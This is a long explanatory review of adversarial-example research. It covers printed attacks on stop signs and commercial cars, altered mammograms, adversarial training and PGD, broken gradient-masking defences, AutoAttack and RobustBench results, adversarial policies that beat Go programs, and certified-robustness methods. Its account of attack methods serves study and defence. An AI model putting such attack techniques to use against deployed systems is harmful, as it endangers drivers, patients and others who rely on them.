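Many accidents have causes other than noise. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that self-driving cars have to cope with stop signs blown over by the wind, junctions where the sign is missing, and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them. They also cite an experiment in which moving one object around in the background sometimes made a network miss or misidentify others. None of these changes is small in any norm, so a network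 could be perfectly stable within the usual limit on perturbation size and still fail on all of them.

### Road signs and whole vehicles

An attacker who wants to fool a car has to alter something in its camera's view in a way that works from many distances and angles. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported in 2019 that printed signs could consistently fool one commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. But a car acts on more than a single picture, so fooling its network does not necessarily change where it stops.

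Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed full-size stop signs carrying patterns from earlier attacks. They filmed the signs beside a road, along the direction of travel, from 4 to 45 metres away and measured how often four networks detected them. They then used these detection rates in a simulated car with software for tracking objects, planning and braking. The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2% against the network alone, but none of the five combinations of attack and network made the car drive through a stop sign in ten trials at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

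The attack also accounts for only about five percentage points of the 71.2%, which is the share of detections missed, averaged over nine ranges of distance. By the same average, the network missed unaltered signs 66% of the time, and it could not detect them at all from more than 20 metres away.

The other attacks failed mainly because they worked at the wrong distance. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. One attack still let the network detect the sign in 90% of pictures taken from 15 to 20 metres away, so the tracking software had registered the sign before the car had to brake. When Wang and colleagues designed an attack that accounted for the sign's apparent size at each distance and the car's braking, the rate of violations rose by around 70%. The first result therefore doesn't show that the rest of the car makes up for a weak network. The simulation may also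 have underestimated the risk, because it dropped detections independently of one another. A real pattern might hide the sign in many pictures in a row, which would make it harder for the tracking software to keep track of the sign.

The same group then tested commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four popular models from 2023 and 2024 past altered stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour signs. They did not know how the cars' networks worked, so they computed the patterns on publicly available networks and relied on them to transfer, meaning to fool the cars' networks too. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, both with stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers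 had reported for transfer between networks.

After detecting a sign for one second, three of the four cars kept it in memory for at least a minute and cleared it only when they passed its position. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a fake sign has to register only once. If there are ten such moments and they are independent, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment hides it throughout only 35% of the time, while a fake sign that works 10% of the time at each moment registers at least once 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the cars, so their low success rate applies only to hiding signs, the harder attack.

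However, memory can't fully explain why attacks failed, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The tests were also small, and the team ran them in easy conditions, driving at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures in three runs with a rate as high as 63%. The team judged success by the sign shown on the driver's display, so the results do not establish whether any car would have failed to brake.

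### Altered mammograms

Medical images pass through computers before anyone looks at them, so an intruder in a hospital's network could alter them digitally. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained one network to detect breast cancer on mammograms and two others to alter the images, one by inserting cancerous-looking tissue and the other by removing it. The detector correctly classified 363 of the 438 original test images. The alterations reversed its decision on 251 of those 363 (69.1%), including 42 of the 44 cancers it had found, which it then classed as negative.

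Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at a mixture of real and altered images and tried to tell them apart. They identified between 29% and 71% of the altered ones. Studying 100 pairs of real and altered images did not reliably help, and two of the five became worse at recognising real images afterwards.

These changes would alter a person's judgement too, so they were not adversarial examples in the sense of small changes that mislead only the network. If an attacker removes every visible trace of a tumour, a network that answers "no cancer" has read the altered image correctly but is wrong about the patient. Even a perfectly stable network would make the same mistake. The remedy is to protect the files, for example by checking that nobody has changed a scan since the machine produced it.

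Zhou and colleagues chose visible changes because they thought a radiologist would probably catch the effects of invisible ones. If the software reports cancer in an image that still looks healthy, the radiologist can see the mismatch. This protection works only while someone examines the image as carefully as they would without the software. A hospital that let a network clear scans without a second look would lose this protection, and invisible changes would then be as dangerous as visible ones.

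### Whether attackers need invisible changes

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make only imperceptible changes to inputs, and found no compelling example. They distinguished attackers who must preserve particular content, those who must avoid looking suspicious, and those who can submit anything they like. Yet more than fifty papers on defences had assumed that the attacker is given a random image and can change it only within a small limit.

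The attacks they found already taking place were cruder. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen to evade copyright-detection software, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers compose images from scratch to get advertisements past filters. Malware writers change their programs in any way that keeps them working. These attackers either have no original to stay close to or have no reason to do so.

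Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no skill or knowledge of the network and works on every car. Computing a subtle pattern to put on the sign takes expertise, and the tests on commercial cars suggest that it will usually fail. Similarly, someone trying to pass a guarded entrance as another person would do better with a good mask than with patterned glasses, because the glasses deceive only the camera and the mask might also deceive the guard.

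This argument has limits. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less noticeable attack can be easier to deny and can go undetected for longer. Passers-by will notice a sign that has been knocked over, but nobody will repair one that looks normal. An insurer or employee who alters thousands of scans or documents also has reason to avoid attention. Computing a perturbation takes little effort once someone has written the software, and an attack on digital files avoids the variations in distance, angle and light that made most of the printed signs fail.

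Small budgets can also be useful in testing even if no attacker stays within them. A network that fails within a small budget will also fail against an attacker who can make any change, because that attacker can choose a small one. But a network that withstands every change of up to 8/255 may still miss a cropped film or a sign with a bag over it, so a developer who expects attackers has to start with what those attackers can do and what they stand to gain.

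## Whether adversarial training is enough

A developer who knows how attackers can alter an input can use adversarial training, in which the network trains on images altered to fool its current version. Supporters can argue that instability is a defect of ordinary training, which scores a network only on unaltered images and never penalises its errors on slightly altered ones. On this view, training a network on its own worst cases makes it more stable, and enough data and computing power can make the remaining instability as small as a use requires. No theorem so far rules this out for photographs.

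### From a slow search to a fast one

Szegedy's team already tried the idea in 2013. As Goodfellow and colleagues recount, training on a mixture of ordinary and altered images helped a network somewhat on new images, but finding each perturbation took so much computation that nobody could experiment with it widely. Their own fast gradient sign method removed this obstacle. They trained a network to minimise

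½ × loss(x, y) + ½ × loss(x + r, y),

where x is a digit, y its label and r the one-step perturbation computed afresh for the network's current weights. Errors on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the team trained on random noise of the same size instead, errors stayed above 86%. In a larger network, adversarial training even reduced errors on unaltered digits, from 1.14% to about 0.78%.

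Goodfellow and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for optimism. A linear classifier cannot give a constant score around each training image and still separate the classes, but a deep network with enough units can approximate any function, including one that does this. Ordinary training does not require the network to learn such a function. Their results were still far from complete stability. The network's average confidence in its remaining errors was 81.4%, and they tested it with the same one-step attack they had used in training.

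### The min-max method

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. They look for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [max over permitted r of loss(θ, x + r, y)].

The inner search (max) looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most on each image. The outer search (min) adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss. If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no permitted perturbation can make the network misclassify it.

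One training step on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. Compute how the loss responds to each pixel value, and move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value has moved more than 8/255 from the original, bring it back to that limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image has moved seven times.
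5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping their original labels.

Steps 1 to 4, called projected gradient descent (PGD), only approximate the inner maximum. The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and because PGD follows the gradient uphill, it stops near the first one it reaches. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but almost equally high. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher ones, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist.

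Brau and colleagues point out that the search for adversarial examples can only underestimate the worst loss, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on that loss without guaranteeing that the loss itself is small. If the search finds a loss of 0.1 on an image where the true maximum is 5, training will barely reduce the network's weakness there.

The quality of the inner search matters a great deal. When large perturbations were allowed, networks trained on one-step perturbations learned to handle those perturbations but had no resistance to PGD. The 17.9% error rate of 2014 may therefore make that network look more stable than it was. Network size matters too. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer to every image, although the same designs were accurate after ordinary training.

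"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that its best digit network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack tried, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a single-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack, so measured robustness depends on how much effort the attacker makes.

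### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences of the period looked better than adversarial training until someone attacked them properly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a 2026 paper on attacks against current multimodal systems, describes this pattern. In its first example, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that attackers could evade ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

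*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding randomness or by processing the image in a way that has no proper gradient. Images that fooled the networks still existed, but the usual search could no longer find them. Biggio's team had met the same effect in 2013. After Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks, accuracy fell to 9% or less for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the seventh.

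The two defences that didn't hide the gradient both trained on adversarial examples. One was Mądry's method, which kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. It held up because the developer runs a strong search for adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly, rather than relying on the attacker's search to fail. A later attacker who runs a similar search therefore has fewer to find.

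The other defences kept failing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen more, even though the inventors of those defences had tried to test them with attacks adapted to them. No single attack strategy worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that such tests can't be automated because each defence needs an attack designed for it.

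### What AutoAttack measures

Researchers had proposed hundreds of defences but still needed a common test for them. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which has no settings for the tester to choose. Croce and Hein identified two reasons why PGD often made networks look more stable than they were. Its steps have a fixed size, so the search can stall. It also usually uses a loss whose gradient can vanish when the network is very confident.

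To illustrate the second problem, suppose the correct class scores 20 points higher than any other. The softmax then gives each other class a probability of at most e⁻²⁰, about two in a billion, and the gradient is small but usable. Multiplying every score by 10 changes no decision, but it lowers that probability to at most e⁻²⁰⁰, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient also becomes zero, so PGD stays where it started and the network passes the test even though it is no more stable than before.

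AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- PGD with automatic step sizes and the usual loss
- the same search with a loss that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled
- FAB, another attack that uses gradients
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and queries the network up to 5,000 times per image

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and withstands all four attacks. One of them, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so it is useful against networks whose gradients are hidden.

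Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 classifiers. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence but don't claim that it finds every weakness. Its estimates have held up fairly well for networks with adversarial training. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a newer attack, BETA, gave about the same results as AutoAttack on leading networks.

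### The best scores and their price

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, uses AutoAttack for its scores. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 of RobustBench's adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network for each task. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The fourth column, calculated from the two accuracies, is the share of the network's correct decisions that an attack within the budget can overturn.

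| Task and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct decisions overturned | Best ordinary network's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 20% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2-norm 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 9% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 40% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21% | 91.0% |

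Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from about 46% to 75% since 2017, which is strong evidence that much of the instability comes from training. But an attacker can still overturn one in five correct decisions, even though the images are tiny and have only ten possible labels. The ImageNet result is similar, despite the attacker being allowed to change each image only half as much.

The CIFAR-10 record also depends partly on a step applied after training. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) takes an adversarially trained network and blocks small variations of its internal values around their average. The same network design had reached 73.71% without this step. The step could also make the gradient less useful to an attacker, so 73.71% is the safer estimate of what adversarial training alone achieves.

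These records date from 2024, and Bunzel found no newer network in the ranking in July 2026. The ranking can't show whether progress on this test has stopped or researchers have stopped submitting networks to it.

Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy by an amount that varies with the task. Bunzel calculated the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between each adversarially trained network and two kinds of ordinary network.

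| Task | Adversarially trained networks | Compared with the best ordinary network | Compared with the same or a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2-norm | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 |

The last column is the fairer measure of how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary networks often have stronger designs. It is still imperfect, because Bunzel had to compare about half the adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of a related design. Only two of the 186 were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by less than half a percentage point. These figures don't show whether Tsipras and colleagues' theorem explains the loss of accuracy.

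Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy depends on how many inputs come from attackers. The best CIFAR-10 network in the ranking is wrong on 6.4% of unaltered images, about 13 times as many as the best ordinary network. If attacks on an ordinary network always succeed and all errors do equal harm, the best ordinary network makes fewer errors overall as long as attackers supply less than about 7% of the images. For an ordinary network of similar design, which is right on 95.34% of unaltered images, the threshold is about 2%. At a hospital with protected files, the attackers' share could be well below both figures. At a border, a single successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary error, which would lower the threshold.

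### Whether more data and computing power can finish the job

Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes a network whose robust accuracy on test images peaked around the hundredth pass through the training data, then fell significantly as training continued. More training images should reduce overfitting, and generative networks can now produce almost any number of them.

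Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this can go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million artificial images. They then fitted formulas such as

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones.

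The formulas showed that the previous record network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on, so the team trained a network less than a third as large on more images. With the same amount of compute, it beat the record by about a point. With more compute, the team reached 73.71% robust accuracy, about three points above the previous record, and 93.68% clean accuracy.

The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect artificial images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The record network used more than 10²¹ operations, so gaining the remaining 16 points would take roughly a billion times as much computation.

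To find out why accuracy should level off, the team examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and the AI model GPT-4 classified the altered versions. The people then classified the originals and did about 25 percentage points better. The team judged that an altered image still fitted its label if at least two of the four gave that label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their labels. For about 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, while the rest showed nothing clear.

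If people classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the level at which the formulas predict networks will stop improving.

The result helps the case for adversarial training, because invalid test images caused some of the network's measured errors. When the team removed these 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rose to 79.49%. The images also suggest that a well-trained network's remaining weaknesses are closer to human ones.

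The same correction also raises the human figure, to 96.46%, so the network is still 17 points behind on images that people can classify. The formulas imply that nobody can afford to close that gap by scaling up current methods. Closing it would require a better training method, which remains possible because the formulas describe only one family of network designs trained in one way. Both the 10³⁰ and the 90% are also uncertain, because the formulas extend far beyond the measurements.

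The two figures near 90% are not directly comparable. AutoAttack altered the images to fool the network, not the people. A network with 90% robust accuracy would withstand attacks aimed at itself, which is a harder test than the people took. The human study also had only three participants, all members of the research team.

The invalid images also matter for whether stability is achievable, because they show that the complete classes, as people judge them, come much closer together than the sampled photographs did. Yang and colleagues measured a gap between CIFAR-10 classes of nearly seven times the usual budget, yet for nearly 300 test images, a change within that budget made most of the people see something else. Training a network to keep its answer on such images would make it stable but wrong, and Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training also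 produce invalid images.

### Changes that the training did not include

Adversarial training protects a network against the perturbations allowed by the budget used in training, and a budget in a different norm allows different ones. A 2-norm budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the maximum-norm budget of 8/255. Conversely, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a 2-norm of 1.7, more than three times the 2-norm budget. Training under one budget therefore leaves out many of the perturbations the other allows.

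Adversarial training gives some protection against perturbations unlike those used in training. Mądry's digit network, trained against maximum-norm perturbations, also resisted fairly large 2-norm ones, but its accuracy dropped sharply once the maximum-norm budget rose a little above the one used in training. Athalye and colleagues describe protection under other norms as limited, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still lists poor transfer between threat models among adversarial training's main weaknesses in 2026. Under ordinary disturbances, adversarially trained networks handle strong noise better than standard networks but can do worse at low contrast.

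*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on more images protects networks against changes that nobody thought to include in training. The study compared 36 image networks, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The team altered ImageNet photographs in six visible ways, including colour shifts, overlaid geometric patterns, blur and other corruptions, and artistic styles, without using the networks' gradients. They then measured how many of each network's correct decisions the changes overturned.

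That share was 3.2 percentage points lower, on average, for each tenfold increase in training images, and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in network size. But large networks usually train on more data. When the team separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in data accounted for a drop of only about half a point, and a tenfold increase in size for a drop of 12.5 points. The best network, DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images and lost 10.3% of its correct decisions. Networks trained on 155 times as many images did slightly worse. More data alone therefore does little to protect against unforeseen changes, at least for networks that train without attacks.

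The team also trained three copies of an older network, ResNet50, on photographs covered with geometric patterns. This training also protected the copies against patterns with new shapes, sizes and angles, but not against patterns in new colours. In a comparison with six people, one of the copies came close to human accuracy on a pattern it had not trained on, while the original ResNet50 failed even when the pattern was faint. The people stayed above 93% at every pattern strength. At the greatest strength, even the best networks misclassified about 13% of the images that people recognised. Training on altered images can teach a network to ignore a whole family of changes, but the developer can't assume it will be the family a person would expect.

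### Stable networks that still disagree with people

Even if a network is stable around ordinary photographs, it may draw the boundaries between categories differently from people on other images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in four adversarially trained ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently gave different answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two answers.

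Each network agreed with individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The majority view of other participants agreed with those choices about 86% of the time. The networks' average has to be 50% because the two networks in each pair give opposite answers to each picture, so exactly one of them agrees with any given person. The experiment could still have found one network that agreed with people consistently more often than the others, but it didn't. The four networks' robust accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%, and the most robust had no advantage in matching people's choices.

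A fairer comparison uses 17 other adversarially trained networks that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These networks clearly share some of people's criteria, as experiments by Gaziv and colleagues had suggested, but not all. The pictures are strange hybrids that a camera would hardly ever record, so we can infer little from the gap about how often such a network fails in ordinary use. But the gap is evidence that a network trained to be stable doesn't necessarily rely on the same things as people.

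### Go programs that learned from their defeats

The game of Go is in some ways an ideal case for adversarial training, because the best programs are far stronger than any person, an opponent can only make legal moves, and playing well against attackers doesn't conflict with playing well in general. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a strategy that reliably beat KataGo, the strongest freely available program. The strategy works because KataGo fails to recognise when a ring-shaped group of its own stones is in danger of capture. A member of the team learned to play it without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

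*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined whether training could remove the weakness. KataGo's developers had already added positions from the attack to its training games, and the new version no longer lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against it. One, trained with 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 91% of its games with a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. That attacker won less often when KataGo searched further ahead. But another, using a new version of the ring strategy, won 56% of its games against a later KataGo even when the program examined about 65,000 positions per move, far more than the 64 or so that are enough for superhuman play.

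The team also ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final program beat all the attackers it had trained against, losing only a few games in a hundred. But the next attacker won 42% of its games when the program searched 65,000 positions per move. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, won 81% when the program searched 512 positions per move, though only 4% when it searched 4,096. The training made attacks require more computing power and made deep search a more effective defence, but it did not remove the weakness.

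Nearly all the successful attacks used some version of the ring. They differed in details that hardly matter to a human player, such as the ring's size and the stones inside it. The program learned to handle each version it had trained against, but it did not learn the general idea that a ring can be captured, which amateurs pick up easily. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer didn't help either, so the convolutional design was not the cause.

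Attacks are harder to find in Go than in image classification. With a budget of 8/255, a few gradient steps search the permitted changes to each training image well enough for adversarial training to make most attacks fail. In Go, an attacker can play any legal sequence of moves, and finding one good strategy takes a long training run. The search for attacks used 18 times as much computing power as the defence, so the program was trained against only nine attackers. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and propose looking for faster ways to find them. Even then, a developer could not tell from a run of victories whether the collection was complete.

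## What mathematical proofs of stability can guarantee

Testing cannot show how stable an adversarially trained network is, because a better attack may succeed where others failed. A certificate removes this doubt for a single decision by proving that no input within a stated distance of the original would change that decision. Researchers can obtain one by checking a network after training, by building a network whose scores cannot change quickly as the input changes, or by taking a vote among the network's decisions on many noisy copies of the input.

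### Checking a trained network

Suppose a tiny network has a single input x, which an attacker can set to any value from −1 to 1. The network computes

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), score = 1.5 − a − b,

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and it decides "A" if the score is positive. Trying a thousand values of x would not prove that the decision is always "A", since a failure could lie between two of them.

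Interval bound propagation sends the whole range of inputs through the network at once. If x lies between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is true but too weak to prove stability, because it ignores that a and b can't both be 1.

One remedy is to split the range, which researchers call branch and bound. If x is zero or more, b is 0 and the score is at least 0.5. If x is zero or less, a is 0 and the score is again at least 0.5. Together, the two cases prove the decision is stable. Another remedy is to use straight lines as bounds. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so a + b is at most 1 and the score is at least 0.5, with no splitting. The leading tools use linear bounds first and split where these are too weak.

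Every ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative may need its own split, and each split can double the number of cases. With 300 such ReLUs, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. According to Brau and colleagues, exact checking of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method guaranteed to be fast on every network would therefore also give us fast ways to solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case.

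*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows why verification is difficult by constructing a network that encodes a logic puzzle. The network's inputs represent statements that are true (1) or false (0), and its output counts how many of the puzzle's conditions they satisfy. Inputs other than 0 and 1 never produce a higher output than the best true-or-false answer. To check whether the output can reach the total number of conditions, a verifier therefore has to determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

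Anyone can confirm a counterexample that a stability check finds by running the network on it. But nobody knows a comparably short method, one that works for every network, to confirm that no counterexample exists, so users usually have to trust the tool when it reports none.

### Building a network whose scores change slowly

Checking one image can take many minutes, which is far too slow for a camera in traffic. If a network's Lipschitz constant L is known, a certificate needs only the scores that the network computes anyway. Under the 2-norm,

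certified radius = (top score − second score)/(L × √2).

The √2 appears because the smallest change that closes a margin of m between two scores lowers the higher one by m/2 and raises the other by m/2. This moves the list of scores by √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2. If L is 1, the input has to move at least as far as the scores do, so a margin of 0.34 gives a radius of 0.34/√2 ≈ 0.24. On a CIFAR-10 image, that is a typical change of about one brightness step per value.

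A large margin is little evidence of stability if the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is unknown. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a much smaller margin, but its decision provably cannot change within a distance of 0.24.

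Szegedy and colleagues had already calculated limits of this kind for AlexNet in 2013. They bounded how much each of its eight main layers can enlarge a change, and these bounds multiply:

2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 ≈ 793,000.

With a margin of 10, the certified radius is 10/(793,000 × 1.414), or about 0.000009. Changing one value in a photograph by a single brightness step is a perturbation of size 0.004, more than 400 times as large, so the certificate covers no other picture that an 8-bit image file can store. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a large bound doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small one rules them out.

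The product is so large because it is calculated as if every layer stretched a change in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer can double a change, so the product of their bounds is 4, but together the two layers leave every input unchanged.

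Developers avoid this problem by designing every layer to have a constant of 1, so that the product is also 1. They mostly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Brau and colleagues describe several ways to keep the weights orthogonal. A penalty during training moves the weights closer to orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it. A formula can instead turn any set of trainable numbers into an orthogonal matrix, or the training procedure can move only between orthogonal matrices.

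In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) chose the last of these, which made much larger networks practical. They also had to replace convolution, because they proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the picture, so their network shifts parts of its data sideways, up and down and mixes them with orthogonal matrices. Most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million weights, while theirs have one to two billion on ImageNet. The share of decisions that are both correct and certified at a radius of 1 is up to 8 percentage points higher than in earlier Lipschitz networks. On a photograph, a radius of 1 still means a typical change of less than one brightness step per value.

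A network with a constant of 1 may still have margins too small for useful certificates, so developers use a training loss that penalises even correct decisions when their margin is too small. More training data also raises certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certificate for the whole budget. However, Brau and colleagues cite measurements on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added only about 5% to certified accuracy.

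### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can certify decisions without any knowledge of the network's inner workings. The developer does the following for each input:

1. Make many copies and add independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
2. Run the network on each copy and count its decisions.
3. Give the most frequent decision as the answer.

Let p₁ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning decision and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation changes the winner if its 2-norm is smaller than

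(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve factor from the earlier formulas, 2.33 for a probability of 0.99 and −2.33 for 0.01. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

The proof works because a small change to the original image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The share of copies that get a given decision therefore can't change abruptly, however erratic the underlying network is. Brau and colleagues show that this is also a Lipschitz guarantee, because each probability, after conversion by Φ⁻¹, changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. When only two decisions occur, the formula gives the same distance that Ford and colleagues used to estimate how far away a flat boundary lies, but for the vote this distance is guaranteed even if the boundary isn't flat. The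 guarantee applies only to the vote, and a single run of the network may be as unstable as before.

More noise gives a larger radius only if the network still recognises the noisy copies. If doubling σ to 1 lowers p₁ to 0.85 and raises p₂ to 0.15, the radius falls from 1.16 to 1.04.

The developer also has to estimate the probabilities from a finite number of runs. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same decision, p₁ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same decision, the radius rises only to about 1.9, and the computation is a hundred times greater. Even with 1,000 copies, a camera system that makes ten decisions a second would need 10,000 runs a second. At 99.9% confidence, about one certificate in a thousand could also be based on an overestimated probability.

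### What verifiers could settle in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP contest tests verification tools on a shared set of problems. For each problem, a tool must prove that a network has a given property, or find a counterexample, within a time limit. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The table gives its results on six of the 24 problem sets.

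| Networks | Weights in each | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Text filters for chatbots and medical questions | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
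| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The overall success rate of 94% is a poor guide to how the tools would do on any particular network. Almost a third of the problems come from the text filters, which are only the last, small part of a language system. A larger network first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the tools check a range for each number, which may include combinations that no sentence produces. The contest also changes from year to year. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, but Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list only 16 problem sets in that year's main part.

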